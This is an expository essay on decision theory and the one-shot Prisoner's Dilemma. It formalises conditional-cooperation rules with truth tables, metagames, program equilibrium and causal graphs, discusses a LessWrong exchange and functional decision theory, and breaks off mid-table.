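# Functional decision theory and conditional cooperation: causal and logical equivalence in "I cooperate if and only if you do"

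## The game, the rule and the notation

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with it in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. Philosophers and game theorists have argued ever since about whether rational players could cooperate in it. One family of answers makes the choice conditional, so that a player cooperates with those who cooperate and defects otherwise.

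A rule such as "I cooperate if and only if you do" fits in one line of English, but stating it precisely enough for a player to follow, and for us to work out what happens when two players follow it, requires some logic and some theory of causation. Judging whether to follow it requires a theory of rational choice. One candidate is functional decision theory, which evaluates an option by the consequences of the player's decision function outputting that option.

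### The payoffs

The players here are "I" and "you", because the rules under discussion use those words. Each of us picks an action, to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's pick. We play once, so neither can punish tomorrow what the other did today. My payoff comes first in each cell:

| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **I defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

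The payoffs in the table correspond to the prison sentences in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a page on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. Each prisoner faces one year in prison. Betraying the other takes a year off the betrayer's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both betray, each serves two. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three years. Each payoff is 3 minus the number of years served.

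The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a gentler story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each decides whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values the cap they start with at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If both keep their caps, each gets 1, and if they swap, each gets 2. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other has both caps, worth 3.

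In both stories cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2. Let *a* be 1 if I cooperate and 0 if I defect, and let *b* be the same for you. My payoff is then

1 + 2*b* − *a*.

My choice affects only the last term, so defecting gives me exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever you do. I get 3 instead of 2 if you cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if you defect. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. To reason this way, I need to know my own payoffs, but I don't need a view about whether you are rational. You can reason the same way, and if we both act on it, we get 1 each instead of the 2 we would each get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone.

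The dominance argument holds your choice fixed while mine varies, so it compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0. If your choice matched mine, the relevant comparison might be 2 with 1, the payoffs on the diagonal of the table. Conditional cooperation is an attempt to make our choices match.

### Two rules

A conditional cooperation rule makes a player's choice depend on what the other player does, would do, or can be expected to do. Two such rules need formalising:

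- **The simple rule:** I cooperate if and only if you cooperate.
- **The nested rule:** I cooperate if and only if you would cooperate if and only if I do.

The nested rule is easier to read with a bracket: I cooperate if and only if (you would cooperate if and only if I do). My choice depends on how yours depends on mine. *AI cooperation in practice*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with a version that puts "I expect" before the bracket. Around 2010 another pseudonymous contributor, Clippy, suggested that people signal the nested rule to one another and let an incorruptible outsider punish anyone who broke it. A reader objected that the sentence, as a logical formula, is equivalent to "you cooperate". Clippy replied that the objection confused logical equivalence with causal equivalence, and they never quite settled the disagreement.

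The philosopher Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is very close to the nested rule. Under reciprocal cooperation, a player cooperates if the other would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and otherwise defects.

The payoff table shows why such rules are attractive. If I managed to follow the simple rule exactly, I would get either 2 or 1, and never the 0 that an unconditional cooperator risks. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a player *unexploitable* if there is no opponent with which it cooperates while the opponent defects. An unexploitable player always gets at least 1, as a habitual defector does, but can also get 2 with a willing partner. If you know that I follow the rule, you can no longer hope for 3 and must choose between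 2 and 1, which gives you a selfish reason to cooperate.

### Actions and rules

An action is something a player does once, while a rule specifies which action the player takes in each of several circumstances. The difference is clearest when one player moves after the other, as in David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. I decide today whether to help with your harvest, and you decide tomorrow whether to help with mine, after seeing what I did. You have two possible actions but four possible rules: help regardless, refuse regardless, do as I did, or do the opposite.

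For you, the simple rule is "do as I did", which is straightforward to follow because you move after me. But Hume's farmers still lose both harvests. Once I have helped, you get 3 by refusing and only 2 by helping. I expect you to refuse, so I don't help. In the only equilibrium of this sequential game, I refuse to help and you would refuse whatever I did.

So a player may abandon even a rule that is easy to follow when it is time to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about conditional strategies in general, since it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention that the player would gain by dropping. It presents such strategies as more convincing when they are read as designs for players, which is how Danielson reads them. On this reading, a rule is a fixed procedure that takes in information about the opponent and returns an action, and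 nobody reconsiders it partway through. Much of the work on programs that read each other's code starts from the same view of rules.

On this view, a player who ignores all information about the opponent also has a rule. Barasz and colleagues call the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot, to distinguish these constant rules from the actions "cooperate" and "defect". The distinction matters because a single act of cooperation might come from CooperateBot or from a conditional cooperator who has met a willing partner, and an opponent would want to treat these two very differently.

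CooperateBot and DefectBot are also the obvious first opponents on which to try a conditional rule. These are the payoffs that each rule would earn if it worked as intended:

| My rule | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple rule | 2 | 1 | 2 (hoped for) |
| Nested rule | 3 | 1 | 2 (hoped for) |

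The two conditional rules give different results against CooperateBot. It would cooperate whether I did or not, so the condition in the nested rule fails, and I defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as the correct response and consider it a fault in a program to cooperate with CooperateBot.

If a program written directly from the definition of reciprocal cooperation plays against its own copy, it is not clear which move it would make, or whether it would move at all. So Danielson had to build an approximation that does cooperate with itself.

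### The biconditional

A stands for "I cooperate" and B for "you cooperate". The symbol ⇔, called the material biconditional, means "if and only if" in propositional logic, the logic of whole sentences combined or modified by words such as "and" and "not". The formula A ⇔ B is true exactly when A and B are both true or both false.

| A | B | A ⇔ B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | we both cooperate |
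| true | false | false | you exploit me |
| false | true | false | I exploit you |
| false | false | true | we both defect |

The formula A ⇔ B is true on the diagonal of the payoff table, where we both cooperate or both defect, so ⇔ is the natural first choice for writing the simple rule. But it expresses less than the English phrase. It doesn't show whose choice responds to whose, because A ⇔ B and B ⇔ A are true in the same rows. It also leaves out what either of us would have done in other circumstances. If we both defect, A ⇔ B is true even if we have never heard of each other and I would have defected against a cooperator too.

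### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph does have direction. It contains a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Suppose that you and I had the same teacher, who was equally likely to have recommended cooperation in games like this one or to have warned us both against it. Each of us, independently, acts on the advice nine times in ten. With T for "the teacher recommended cooperation", the graph is

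A ← T → B.

No arrow joins A and B, yet our choices tend to agree. An onlooker who learns that I cooperated can infer with probability 0.9 that the teacher recommended it. The probability that you cooperate is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

up from 0.5 before the onlooker learned anything.

Now suppose that a hypnotist makes me cooperate. This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and cuts the variable's links to its own causes. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this method, writes it with the operator "do". Here do(A) deletes the arrow from T to A, so my cooperation is no longer evidence about the teacher, and the probability that you cooperate stays at 0.5.

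Both numbers are correct answers to different questions. An onlooker who hears that I cooperated should expect you to cooperate with probability 0.82, while one who watches the hypnotist at work should stay at 0.5. With Hume's farmers, the graph has an arrow from A to B, and if your rule is to do as I did, intervening on my action changes yours. The formula A ⇔ B can be true in either graph.

### Prediction

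In the one-shot game neither of us sees the other's action before choosing, so a conditional rule has to run on something else, and the usual candidate is prediction. To predict you is to form an expectation of your action before you act, by a method that makes the two tend to match. A lucky guess doesn't qualify. I might rely on your character, your record or, if you are a program, your code. In each case some earlier fact about you shapes both my expectation and your later action:

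my prediction ← your disposition → your action.

This is the teacher's graph again with other labels. Your action does not reach back in time and cause my prediction.

How well people can do this is an empirical matter. The philosopher David Gauthier calls a player *transparent* if others can see their intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are transparent, but we predict each other's behaviour often enough to count as at least "translucent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries could be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public.

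Barasz and colleagues quote an argument for cooperation, in J. V. Howard's wording, that relies only on the players' similarity. The argument is that you are as rational as I am and in the same situation, so you will reach whatever conclusion I reach, as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Either we both get 1 or we both get 2, so I should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues instead start from what they call a stronger assumption, that each player has some ability to predict the other's actions. This demands more of the players but does not require them to be alike, since a player can predict DefectBot perfectly without resembling it.

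To follow the simple rule, I only need to predict whether you will cooperate, but to follow the nested rule, I need to predict both what you would do if I cooperated and what you would do if I defected. I will either cooperate or defect, so your actual choice can confirm at most one of these two predictions.

### The order of work

Turning either sentence into a rule that a player can follow takes several steps, best taken in order. The first is to state exactly which fact about you must hold before I cooperate. The second is to say what kind of link between our choices this condition relies on, since a physical influence, a statistical association and a shared computation support different inferences. The third is to specify how I check whether the condition holds, for instance by comparing your program with mine, running it, or proving something about it.

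Once both players' procedures are specified, we can compute which pairs of actions are consistent with both rules. There may not be exactly one. If I do the same as you and you do the opposite of me, no pair satisfies both rules, and if each of us imitates the other, two pairs do. The last question is whether to follow the rule. That depends on what the rule would get me, and it also requires answering the dominance argument that, with your choice held fixed, defecting raises my payoff by 1.

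## Writing the condition: why a material biconditional fails and a response function does better

We can test whether A ⇔ B can serve as the simple rule by treating it as a promise. If I promise that a formula will be true, I should be able to keep the promise by choosing my own action, whatever you do. Someone who knows what each of us promised should also be able to work out how we will act. Formulas built from A, B and ⇔ do badly on both requirements.

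### Four failures

Suppose that we both promise to match. I assert A ⇔ B and you assert B ⇔ A.

| A | B | A ⇔ B | B ⇔ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | true |

My promise excludes two of the four outcomes, and yours excludes the same two. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain, so we don't know whether we will get 2 each or 1 each. Our promises don't ensure the better outcome, because each of us is committed only to doing whatever the other does, and neither rule includes a step that compares the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that if two players each intend to imitate the other, nothing determines which of the two outcomes they would reach.

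The identical columns also show that the formula has no direction. Neither formula can distinguish the case where I do whatever you do, and you effectively choose for both of us, from the case where you do whatever I do, and I choose.

Now suppose I promise to do the same as you, and you promise to do the opposite of me. We can write your promise as B ⇔ ¬A, where ¬ means "not".

| A | B | A ⇔ B | B ⇔ ¬A |
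|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

No row makes both promises true. Yet each of us could promise in good faith and keep that promise against an opponent whose action is fixed. For example, I can cooperate with CooperateBot, and you can defect against it. When we play each other, at least one of us must break a promise, but logic alone doesn't determine which of us will or what we will do.

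The nested rule fails in a stranger way. Written with the same symbol, it is A ⇔ (B ⇔ A).

| A | B | B ⇔ A | A ⇔ (B ⇔ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

The last column is the same as the column for B. We can also show this without the table, because the order and grouping of a string of biconditionals don't affect its truth value. So A ⇔ (B ⇔ A) is equivalent to (A ⇔ A) ⇔ B. Since A ⇔ A is always true, the whole formula reduces to B. This means I keep my promise exactly when you cooperate, whatever I do.

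Treating the formula as an instruction works no better. Suppose I am playing DefectBot. If I plan to defect, B ⇔ A is true because we would both be defecting, so my condition for cooperating is met and I should cooperate. But if I plan to cooperate, B ⇔ A is false and I should defect, so neither plan is stable. Against CooperateBot, both plans are stable, because the condition holds if I plan to cooperate and fails if I plan to defect. The nested rule in English has a definite answer in both cases, which is to defect.

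### The exchange on LessWrong

Clippy's post *To signal effectively, use a non-human, non-stoppable enforcer* proposed an enforcer that would keep a database of people's names, the decision theory each person had committed to, and the penalty each would suffer for deviating from it. The nested rule was the model entry. In the comments, a reader showed the cancellation with a truth table and concluded that announcing the rule carries no more information or persuasive power than announcing "you will cooperate with me".

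If the enforcer checked the formula against what actually happened, it would punish me exactly when you defected, so it would not punish me for defecting if you had cooperated.

Clippy accepted the truth table but denied that it mattered: "It is logically equivalent, but it is not equivalent decision-theoretically." I can choose my action, and I can make it depend on yours or on how yours depends on mine. But I can't adopt "you cooperate" as my decision theory, because your action isn't one of my options. So promising how I will respond to you is different from promising that you will act in some way.

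Clippy also argued that if you adopt the mirror image of my rule, B ⇔ (A ⇔ B), then both formulas are true only if we both cooperate. The reader agreed, but explained that this happens because my formula reduces to B and yours reduces to A. We would get the same result if each of us declared that the other was going to cooperate, which nobody would find reassuring.

They also disagreed about what I control. Clippy held that although I can't set the truth value of B, I can set the truth value of A ⇔ (B ⇔ A). The reader objected that the table shows the whole formula's value depends on B alone, so you could make me break my promise just by defecting.

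The reader was right about the formula, including on the question of control. But the formula translates the English sentence badly, and on that point Clippy's side had the better case. Another participant gave the clearest evidence. If you cooperate no matter what, a player following the simple rule cooperates with you and one following the nested rule defects, so the nested rule does give some instruction. If you defect no matter what, it is false that you would cooperate if and only if I did, yet the truth table counts B ⇔ A as true when we both defect. The participant suspected that the rule needed a stronger logic.

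Clippy tried to illustrate the difference between causal and logical equivalence with a story about paperclips scattered on the ground, but the reader found it unconvincing. Clippy later conceded that a rigorous statement of the rule would need more than the formula, including what each party reliably expects of the other. The two could then at least agree on a better sentence.

### Adding expectations

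The better sentence was roughly "I will cooperate if and only if I expect that (you will cooperate if and only if you expect that I will cooperate)."

This helps because I can always keep a promise of the form A ⇔ X if the truth of X doesn't depend on what I do and I can find out whether X is true. I cooperate if X is true and defect if it is false. The formula A ⇔ (B ⇔ A) doesn't meet the first condition, because its X contains my own action. Putting "I expect that" in front of the bracket turns X into a fact about my state of mind, which I can check before I act. I might expect you to match me and be wrong, so the truth values of A and B no longer determine the truth value of X, and the two occurrences of A no longer cancel. Philosophers call the position after "I expect that" an *intensional context*, meaning that replacing a sentence there with another of the same truth value can change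 the truth value of the whole.

"Expect" still needs a definition, and one option is "can prove". But no definition will fix the sentence's other problem, which is that the inner "if and only if" is still a material biconditional. Suppose I am certain that you will defect and that you expect me to defect. Then I believe both sides of the inner biconditional are false, so I expect the biconditional to be true. The rule therefore requires me to cooperate, and I get 0 from an opponent I had correctly identified as a defector.

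A different reader proposed a repair that avoids this. Let E stand for "you predict that I cooperate". I could then be in any of four situations, depending on whether E is true and whether you plan to cooperate, and the reader wanted to cooperate in only one of them. For instance, if you predict that I will cooperate but plan to defect, I should defy the prediction and defect too.

| E | B | B ⇔ E | (B ⇔ E) and B | My action |
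|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | cooperate |
| true | false | false | false | defect |
| false | true | false | false | defect |
| false | false | true | false | defect |

The rule is A ⇔ ((B ⇔ E) and B). The extra "and B" takes care of the bottom row, which is the one that got me into trouble a moment ago. The condition is true only if B and E are both true, so the rule shortens to A ⇔ (B and E): I cooperate if and only if you cooperate and predict that I will. (The shortening assumes that planning to cooperate and actually cooperating are the same fact. If you could plan one thing and do another, we would need another letter.)

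This is close to the simple rule, as its inventor noticed. The two differ only if you cooperate while predicting that I will defect, in which case I may defect and collect 3 without breaking my word. The reader who raised the original objection thought that even this difference disappears if you believe my announcement. If I announced the simple rule and you believed me, you would expect me to cooperate whenever you did, so you would never cooperate while expecting me to defect.

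But the repaired rule is weaker than it looks when predictions are good. Suppose you predict me perfectly, so that E is true exactly when A is. Then A ⇔ (B and E) becomes A ⇔ (B and A), and this is true in three of the four rows:

| A | B | B and A | A ⇔ (B and A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true |

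My promise excludes only the outcome where I cooperate and you defect, so I could keep it by defecting against everybody. If you follow the mirror-image rule and I predict you perfectly too, your promise excludes only the outcome where you cooperate and I defect. Together the two promises leave mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the same outcomes that A ⇔ B allows.

The rule also has trouble with unconditional cooperators. Suppose you would cooperate with anybody, and you happen to predict correctly that I will cooperate. B and E are both true, so I cooperate and get 2, although I could have got 3 by defecting. B and E represent what you do and what you predict, but not whether what you do depends on what you predict, which is what the nested rule was about.

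### Response functions

A *response function* describes the dependence directly by specifying what a player would do for each possible choice of the other player. I have two choices and you can answer each in two ways, so there are four response functions. These are the four rules that were open to the second of Hume's farmers.

| Your response function | If I cooperate, you | If I defect, you | My payoff if I cooperate | My payoff if I defect |
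|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | 0 | 1 |
| Match | cooperate | defect | 2 | 1 |
| Oppose | defect | cooperate | 0 | 3 |

Under the nested rule, I cooperate if your response function is "match" and defect otherwise. "Match" means that you would cooperate if I cooperated and defect if I defected. The first requirement protects me from exploitation, and the second stops me from giving up 1 to cooperate with someone who would have cooperated anyway. I therefore defect against DefectBot, which fails the first requirement, and CooperateBot, which fails the second.

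The last two columns show that "match" is the only response function against which I get a higher payoff by cooperating (2) than by defecting (1). Against the other three, I do better by defecting. So a player who knew your response function and cared only about their own payoff would do what the nested rule requires.

No formula in A and B, however long, can express this condition. Your response function has two entries, one for each action I could take, and the actual outcome shows only the entry for the action I took. A formula in A and B has one truth value for each combination of their values, so when we both cooperate, it has the same value whether you are CooperateBot or a reciprocator.

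Response functions also show how the two rules differ. The simple rule is itself a response function, "match", which takes an action as its input. The nested rule takes a response function as its input.

### Nigel Howard's metagame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such rules systematically. His 1971 analysis uses layers of *metagames*, in which a player chooses a rule for responding to the other player's choices instead of choosing an action.

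The bottom layer is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which we each choose an action. In the next layer, I choose an action and you choose one of the four response functions. Hume's farmers play this game, and in its only equilibrium I defect and you always defect. In the layer above that, you still choose one of the four response functions, but I choose a rule that assigns an action to each of them. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such rules.

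I can write each of my rules as four letters, C for cooperate and D for defect, in the order of the table above. CCCC cooperates with everyone and DDDD defects against everyone. The nested rule is DDCD, because it cooperates only with the third response function, "match".

With 16 rules for me and 4 response functions for you, there are 64 pairings, and each produces exactly one outcome. My rule determines my action from your response function, and your response function then determines your action from mine. For example, if I follow DDCD and you oppose, I defect, so you cooperate, and I get 3. The impossible pair of promises, one to match and one to oppose, doesn't arise because only you are responding to an action, so the calculation is never circular.

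To check for an equilibrium, first hold my rule fixed at DDCD and see what you can get:

| Your response function | I | You | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | defect | cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | 1 |
| Match | cooperate | cooperate | 2 |
| Oppose | defect | cooperate | 0 |

You do best by matching. If your response function stays fixed at "match", each of my 16 rules either cooperates with you, which gets me 2, or defects, which gets me 1. DDCD already gets me 2, so I can't improve on it. Neither of us gains by switching alone, and we both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nigel Howard found that an equilibrium with mutual cooperation exists at this level, whichever of us has the 16 rules, and at every higher level.

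If we check all 64 pairings with our payoffs, we find two other equilibria. One pairs "match" with CDCD, which cooperates with players who match and with those who always cooperate. It also gives us 2 each. The other pairs "always defect" with DDDD and gives us 1 each, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If I am going to defect whatever your response function is, you gain nothing by choosing "match", and if you are going to defect whatever I do, I gain nothing by being willing to cooperate.

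I have a good reason to prefer DDCD, though. It picks the better action against every one of your four response functions, so none of my other 15 rules does better against any of them, and each does worse against at least one. This is a dominance argument like the one for defecting in the original game, except that it holds your *response function* fixed rather than your *action*. If I accept this argument and you know that I do, you should match, and we both cooperate.

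The new argument depends on the assumption that your response function is fixed. Once I have cooperated, you would gain 1 by defecting instead of matching, so I need a reason to think you won't.

Game theorists disagreed about how to interpret this. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport argued that two equally rational players must make the same choice. J. V. Howard (1988; not Nigel Howard) notes that Rapoport did not press that argument strongly and later supported the metagame analysis instead. In *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), Nigel Howard described his solution as descriptive and not normative. On that view, finding a cooperative equilibrium in the metagame helps to describe how players might come to cooperate, but leaves open whether they ought to.

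### When both players want the same rule

The metagame works because we have different roles. You respond to my action, and I respond to your response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how two players would decide who takes which role, and this is a serious difficulty. If we both match, we are back to two possible outcomes and no way to choose between them. If we both follow DDCD, there is no outcome, because my rule needs one of the four response functions as its input and you have given me a rule that itself needs a response function as input. So we can't use the hierarchy to work out how DDCD fares against a copy of itself, which is the case a would-be cooperator most wants to know about.

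We could ask a referee to assign the jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the farmers' game in which each player writes down an action to take if they move first and a response function to use if they move second, and a referee then draws lots. Both players defect in the only equilibrium of that game. One level up, the same lottery can produce cooperation. Suppose each of us writes down "match" for the lower job and DDCD for the upper one. Whichever job each of us gets, we both cooperate, and neither of us could have gained by writing something else. But we need a referee, and we must have agreed to play at that level.

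Adding more levels doesn't remove the problem. To respond to my 16 rules, you need a rule that assigns an action to each of them, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 such rules. To respond to yours, I would need one of 2^65,536. In general, there are 2^*n* ways to assign one of two actions to *n* rules, and 2^*n* is always bigger than *n*. So no level can contain all the rules for responding to that same level, and one player must always be on a higher level than the other.

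One way out is to allow only rules that can be written as computer programs, rather than every possible rule. A program can take any program as input, including a copy of itself. Peter Danielson took this approach instead of confining his players to Nigel Howard's hierarchy. Both players can then use the same rule, but the circularity returns because each program may have to compute what the other does.

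Philosophers had already discussed this circularity without reference to programs. David Gauthier defended the disposition of a *constrained maximiser*, a player who is disposed to cooperate with those they expect to cooperate and to defect against everyone else. Holly Smith objected that this disposition is circular. When two constrained maximisers meet, I cooperate if I expect you to cooperate. To know whether you will, I need to know whether you expect me to cooperate, which depends on what you think I expect of you, and so on. If all our expectations are accurate, the two dispositions together amount to A ⇔ B, which is true whether we both cooperate or both defect. I think this is a good objection to the definition by itself, but it doesn't rule out a constrained maximiser with some further procedure for forming an expectation.

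Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, instead accept the circle and ask which outcomes are consistent with it. They aim to make precise the idea of a player who says "I will cooperate if he will". They represent each player's strategy as a tree of decisions. Each fork has a condition, and the player takes one branch if it is true and the other if it is false. Unusually, a condition can refer to what the other players do later, and even to what the player itself does.

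In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma each tree has a single fork, with cooperation on one branch and defection on the other. An outcome is *coherent* if the conditions justify every decision that every player makes in it. To find the coherent outcomes, we go through the four possible outcomes one at a time. In each, we check that I cooperate exactly if my condition is true there, and that you cooperate exactly if yours is. Here are the results for some of the rules discussed above:

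| I cooperate if | You cooperate if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| you cooperate | I cooperate | both cooperate; both defect |
| you cooperate | I defect | none |
| you defect | I defect | only I cooperate; only you cooperate |
| B ⇔ A | always | both cooperate; only you cooperate |
| B ⇔ A | never | none |
| B ⇔ A | A ⇔ B | both cooperate |

The last line supports Clippy's claim that two players with the nested rule would both cooperate. But the two lines above it show the problem with writing the rule as a material biconditional. The same condition allows two outcomes against CooperateBot and none against DefectBot, even though these are the easiest opponents to understand.

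Van der Hoek and colleagues identify a condition under which there is exactly one coherent outcome. They also show that deciding whether an encounter has any coherent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With two players and one round, there are only four outcomes to check, so this hardly matters, but the number grows quickly with more players and rounds.

The more pressing problem for a player is that the condition may not determine a single action. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that in many interesting cases there are several consistent outcomes or none, so the approach doesn't give the players an algorithm. Suppose we both promise to match each other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with our promises. If I do my part in the first and you do your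 part in the second, I cooperate while you defect, so I get 0 and you get 3.

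## Naming the link: causal dependence, correlation and logical dependence

You have little reason to rely on my promise to match your choice unless something makes our choices match. A truth table can't show what makes them match. Clippy's story about scattered paperclips was meant to make this point, and both Clippy and the reader who rejected it were partly right.

### The paperclips

An overturned truck would scatter paperclips on the ground, and so would a careless paperclip maker. Clips on the ground suggest that a truck has overturned, and if a careless maker has just been at work, there are clips on the ground. Each inference looks reasonable, but we can't chain them to conclude from the maker's carelessness that a truck has probably overturned, because the maker already accounts for the clips.

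Clippy's diagnosis was that the situation has a causal structure that the chain of "if … then" sentences leaves out:

truck → clips ← maker.

Both arrows point to the clips, and no path of arrows leads from the maker to the truck. Suppose the two accidents are independent, each with probability 0.1, and clips lie on the ground exactly when at least one accident has happened. The probability of clips is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Someone who sees the clips and knows nothing else should assign a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, to an overturned truck. If they then learn of the accident involving the maker, that probability falls back to 0.1.

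The reader replied that if the argument's arrows stand for material implication, the "if … then" of propositional logic, the argument is valid but its premises are false. "If there are clips on the ground, a truck has probably overturned" would have to hold even when we know that the maker dropped the clips, and nobody who imagines Clippy's story believes that. The premises are realistic only if we read the arrows causally.

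The example shows that evidence doesn't behave like implication. Adding a premise to a valid argument never removes the conclusion, whereas adding a fact about the maker took the probability of the truck from 0.53 to 0.1. But the example doesn't count against the reduction of A ⇔ (B ⇔ A) to B, because that reduction uses no premises about the world that could be false. To avoid the reduction, Clippy needed a causal reading of the formula, and the reader saw two obstacles. First, if ⇔ stands for causal arrows in both directions, A and B cause each other, which is a loop. Second, I am supposed to be deciding whether to make A true, but the reader argued that in Pearl's graphs no arrow points to a variable that someone sets from outside. Clippy conceded that the formula was not literally a causal network, but maintained that the rule behind it obeyed "causal equivalence".

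Neither of them defined "causal equivalence". One reasonable definition is that two causal models are equivalent if every intervention has the same result in both. By this test, "I do whatever you do" and "you do whatever I do" are not causally equivalent, although A ⇔ B describes both. For example, a hypnotist who makes me cooperate changes your action only if you are copying me.

### Three links and their tests

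Copying is only one reason our choices might agree. Your choice *causally depends* on mine if an intervention on my act would change yours. Our choices are *correlated* if learning what I did should change what an onlooker expects you to do. They are *logically dependent* if we both compute the same function, so our outputs must agree.

The tests can give different results. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that sets out the theory of that name, describes two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one is in Paris and the other in Tokyo, a technician who forces the Paris display to show 7000 doesn't change the 7336 shown in Tokyo, so there is no causal dependence. Yet someone who hasn't done the sum and sees 7336 in Paris can be fairly sure of seeing 7336 in Tokyo, though not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry. The calculators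 agree because they both add, even though their designs may differ.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. So, strictly speaking, each calculator depends on addition, not on the other calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the function as an object only to simplify the exposition, and take no view on whether such objects exist.

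Two calculators can agree about 6288 + 1048 without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, but if aliens on the other side of the universe discovered arithmetic independently and built a calculator, it would give the same answer as one built by humans.

The agreement is evidence only for someone who doesn't know the answer. If I have already worked out that the sum is 7336, I learn nothing new about Tokyo from seeing it in Paris. A player who is still deliberating is usually like someone who hasn't finished the sum, because the deliberation is the calculation.

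Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. In their example, a scribe watches the Paris calculator and writes down what it shows, so her note causally depends on the calculator's output. They say the note also subjunctively depends on that output, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. The claim holds if subjunctive dependence means only "if this had been different, that would have been different too", but it fails under the stricter definition, that two systems compute the same function. The scribe copies the sum rather than adding, and only she and the calculator together compute it. Similarly, paperclips scattered by a truck causally depend on the truck, though it computes nothing in the ordinary sense. "Logical dependence" is best kept for the stricter meaning, because otherwise it would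 cover every causal link and no longer distinguish logical from causal dependence.

They also claim that correlation alone does not entail subjunctive dependence. Suppose that both calculators happen to be pink. If the scribe in Paris had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A single coincidence is hardly a correlation, but the claim also holds when the colours are correlated. If a factory paints each batch one colour and both calculators come from the same batch, a pink calculator in Paris is good evidence of a pink one in Tokyo. But repainting the one in Paris would not change the one in Tokyo, and neither calculator computes its own colour.

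| Pair | Does intervening on one change the other? | Is one evidence of the other? | Do both compute the same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned truck; clips on the ground | yes | yes | no |
| Overturned truck; careless maker | no | only once we have seen the clips | no |
| Colours of two calculators from one batch | no | yes | no |
| Paris display; scribe's note | yes | yes | only by copying |
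| Paris display; Tokyo display | no | yes, if we don't know the sum | yes |

A player could base the simple rule on any of the three links. The farmer who moves second can rely on causal dependence, because he sees what the first farmer did. Someone who judges you by your reputation relies on correlation. A program that works out what your program will do relies on logical dependence.

Logical dependence also comes in degrees. A predictor doesn't have to be my duplicate, and Yudkowsky and Soares think of a reliable one as carrying an accurate model of my decision function, which is in effect a mental twin of me. Insofar as the model is accurate, the prediction and my action must agree. Occasional mistakes by the predictor weaken the link but don't remove it.

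### Mutual prediction without a loop

Suppose that I cooperate if and only if I predict that you will, and you cooperate if and only if you predict that I will. Neither of our actions causes the other, although each seems to depend on the other. Each of us has made a prediction by the time the other acts, so if a hypnotist seized control of me at the last moment, your action would not change. A causal graph should therefore have no arrow from my action (A) to yours (B), or from B to A. Pearl's graphs couldn't include both arrows anyway, because they don't allow loops.

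*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a notation that suits this case. A *mechanised causal graph* has object-level nodes and mechanism nodes. The object-level nodes are ordinary variables, such as my action or your prediction. Each has its own *mechanism* as an additional parent, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the player's *decision rule*, so the rule has its own node, separate from the action it produces.

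Leaving out the mechanisms of the predictions, we can draw mutual prediction in two lines:

my rule ⇢ your prediction of me → your action ← your rule

your rule ⇢ my prediction of you → my action ← my rule

Every arrow leads from a rule to a prediction, or from a rule or a prediction to an action. No arrow leads back, so there is no loop. The dashed arrows stand for a shared computation and the solid ones for physical influence:

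| Arrow | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| my rule → my action | I carry out my rule | physical |
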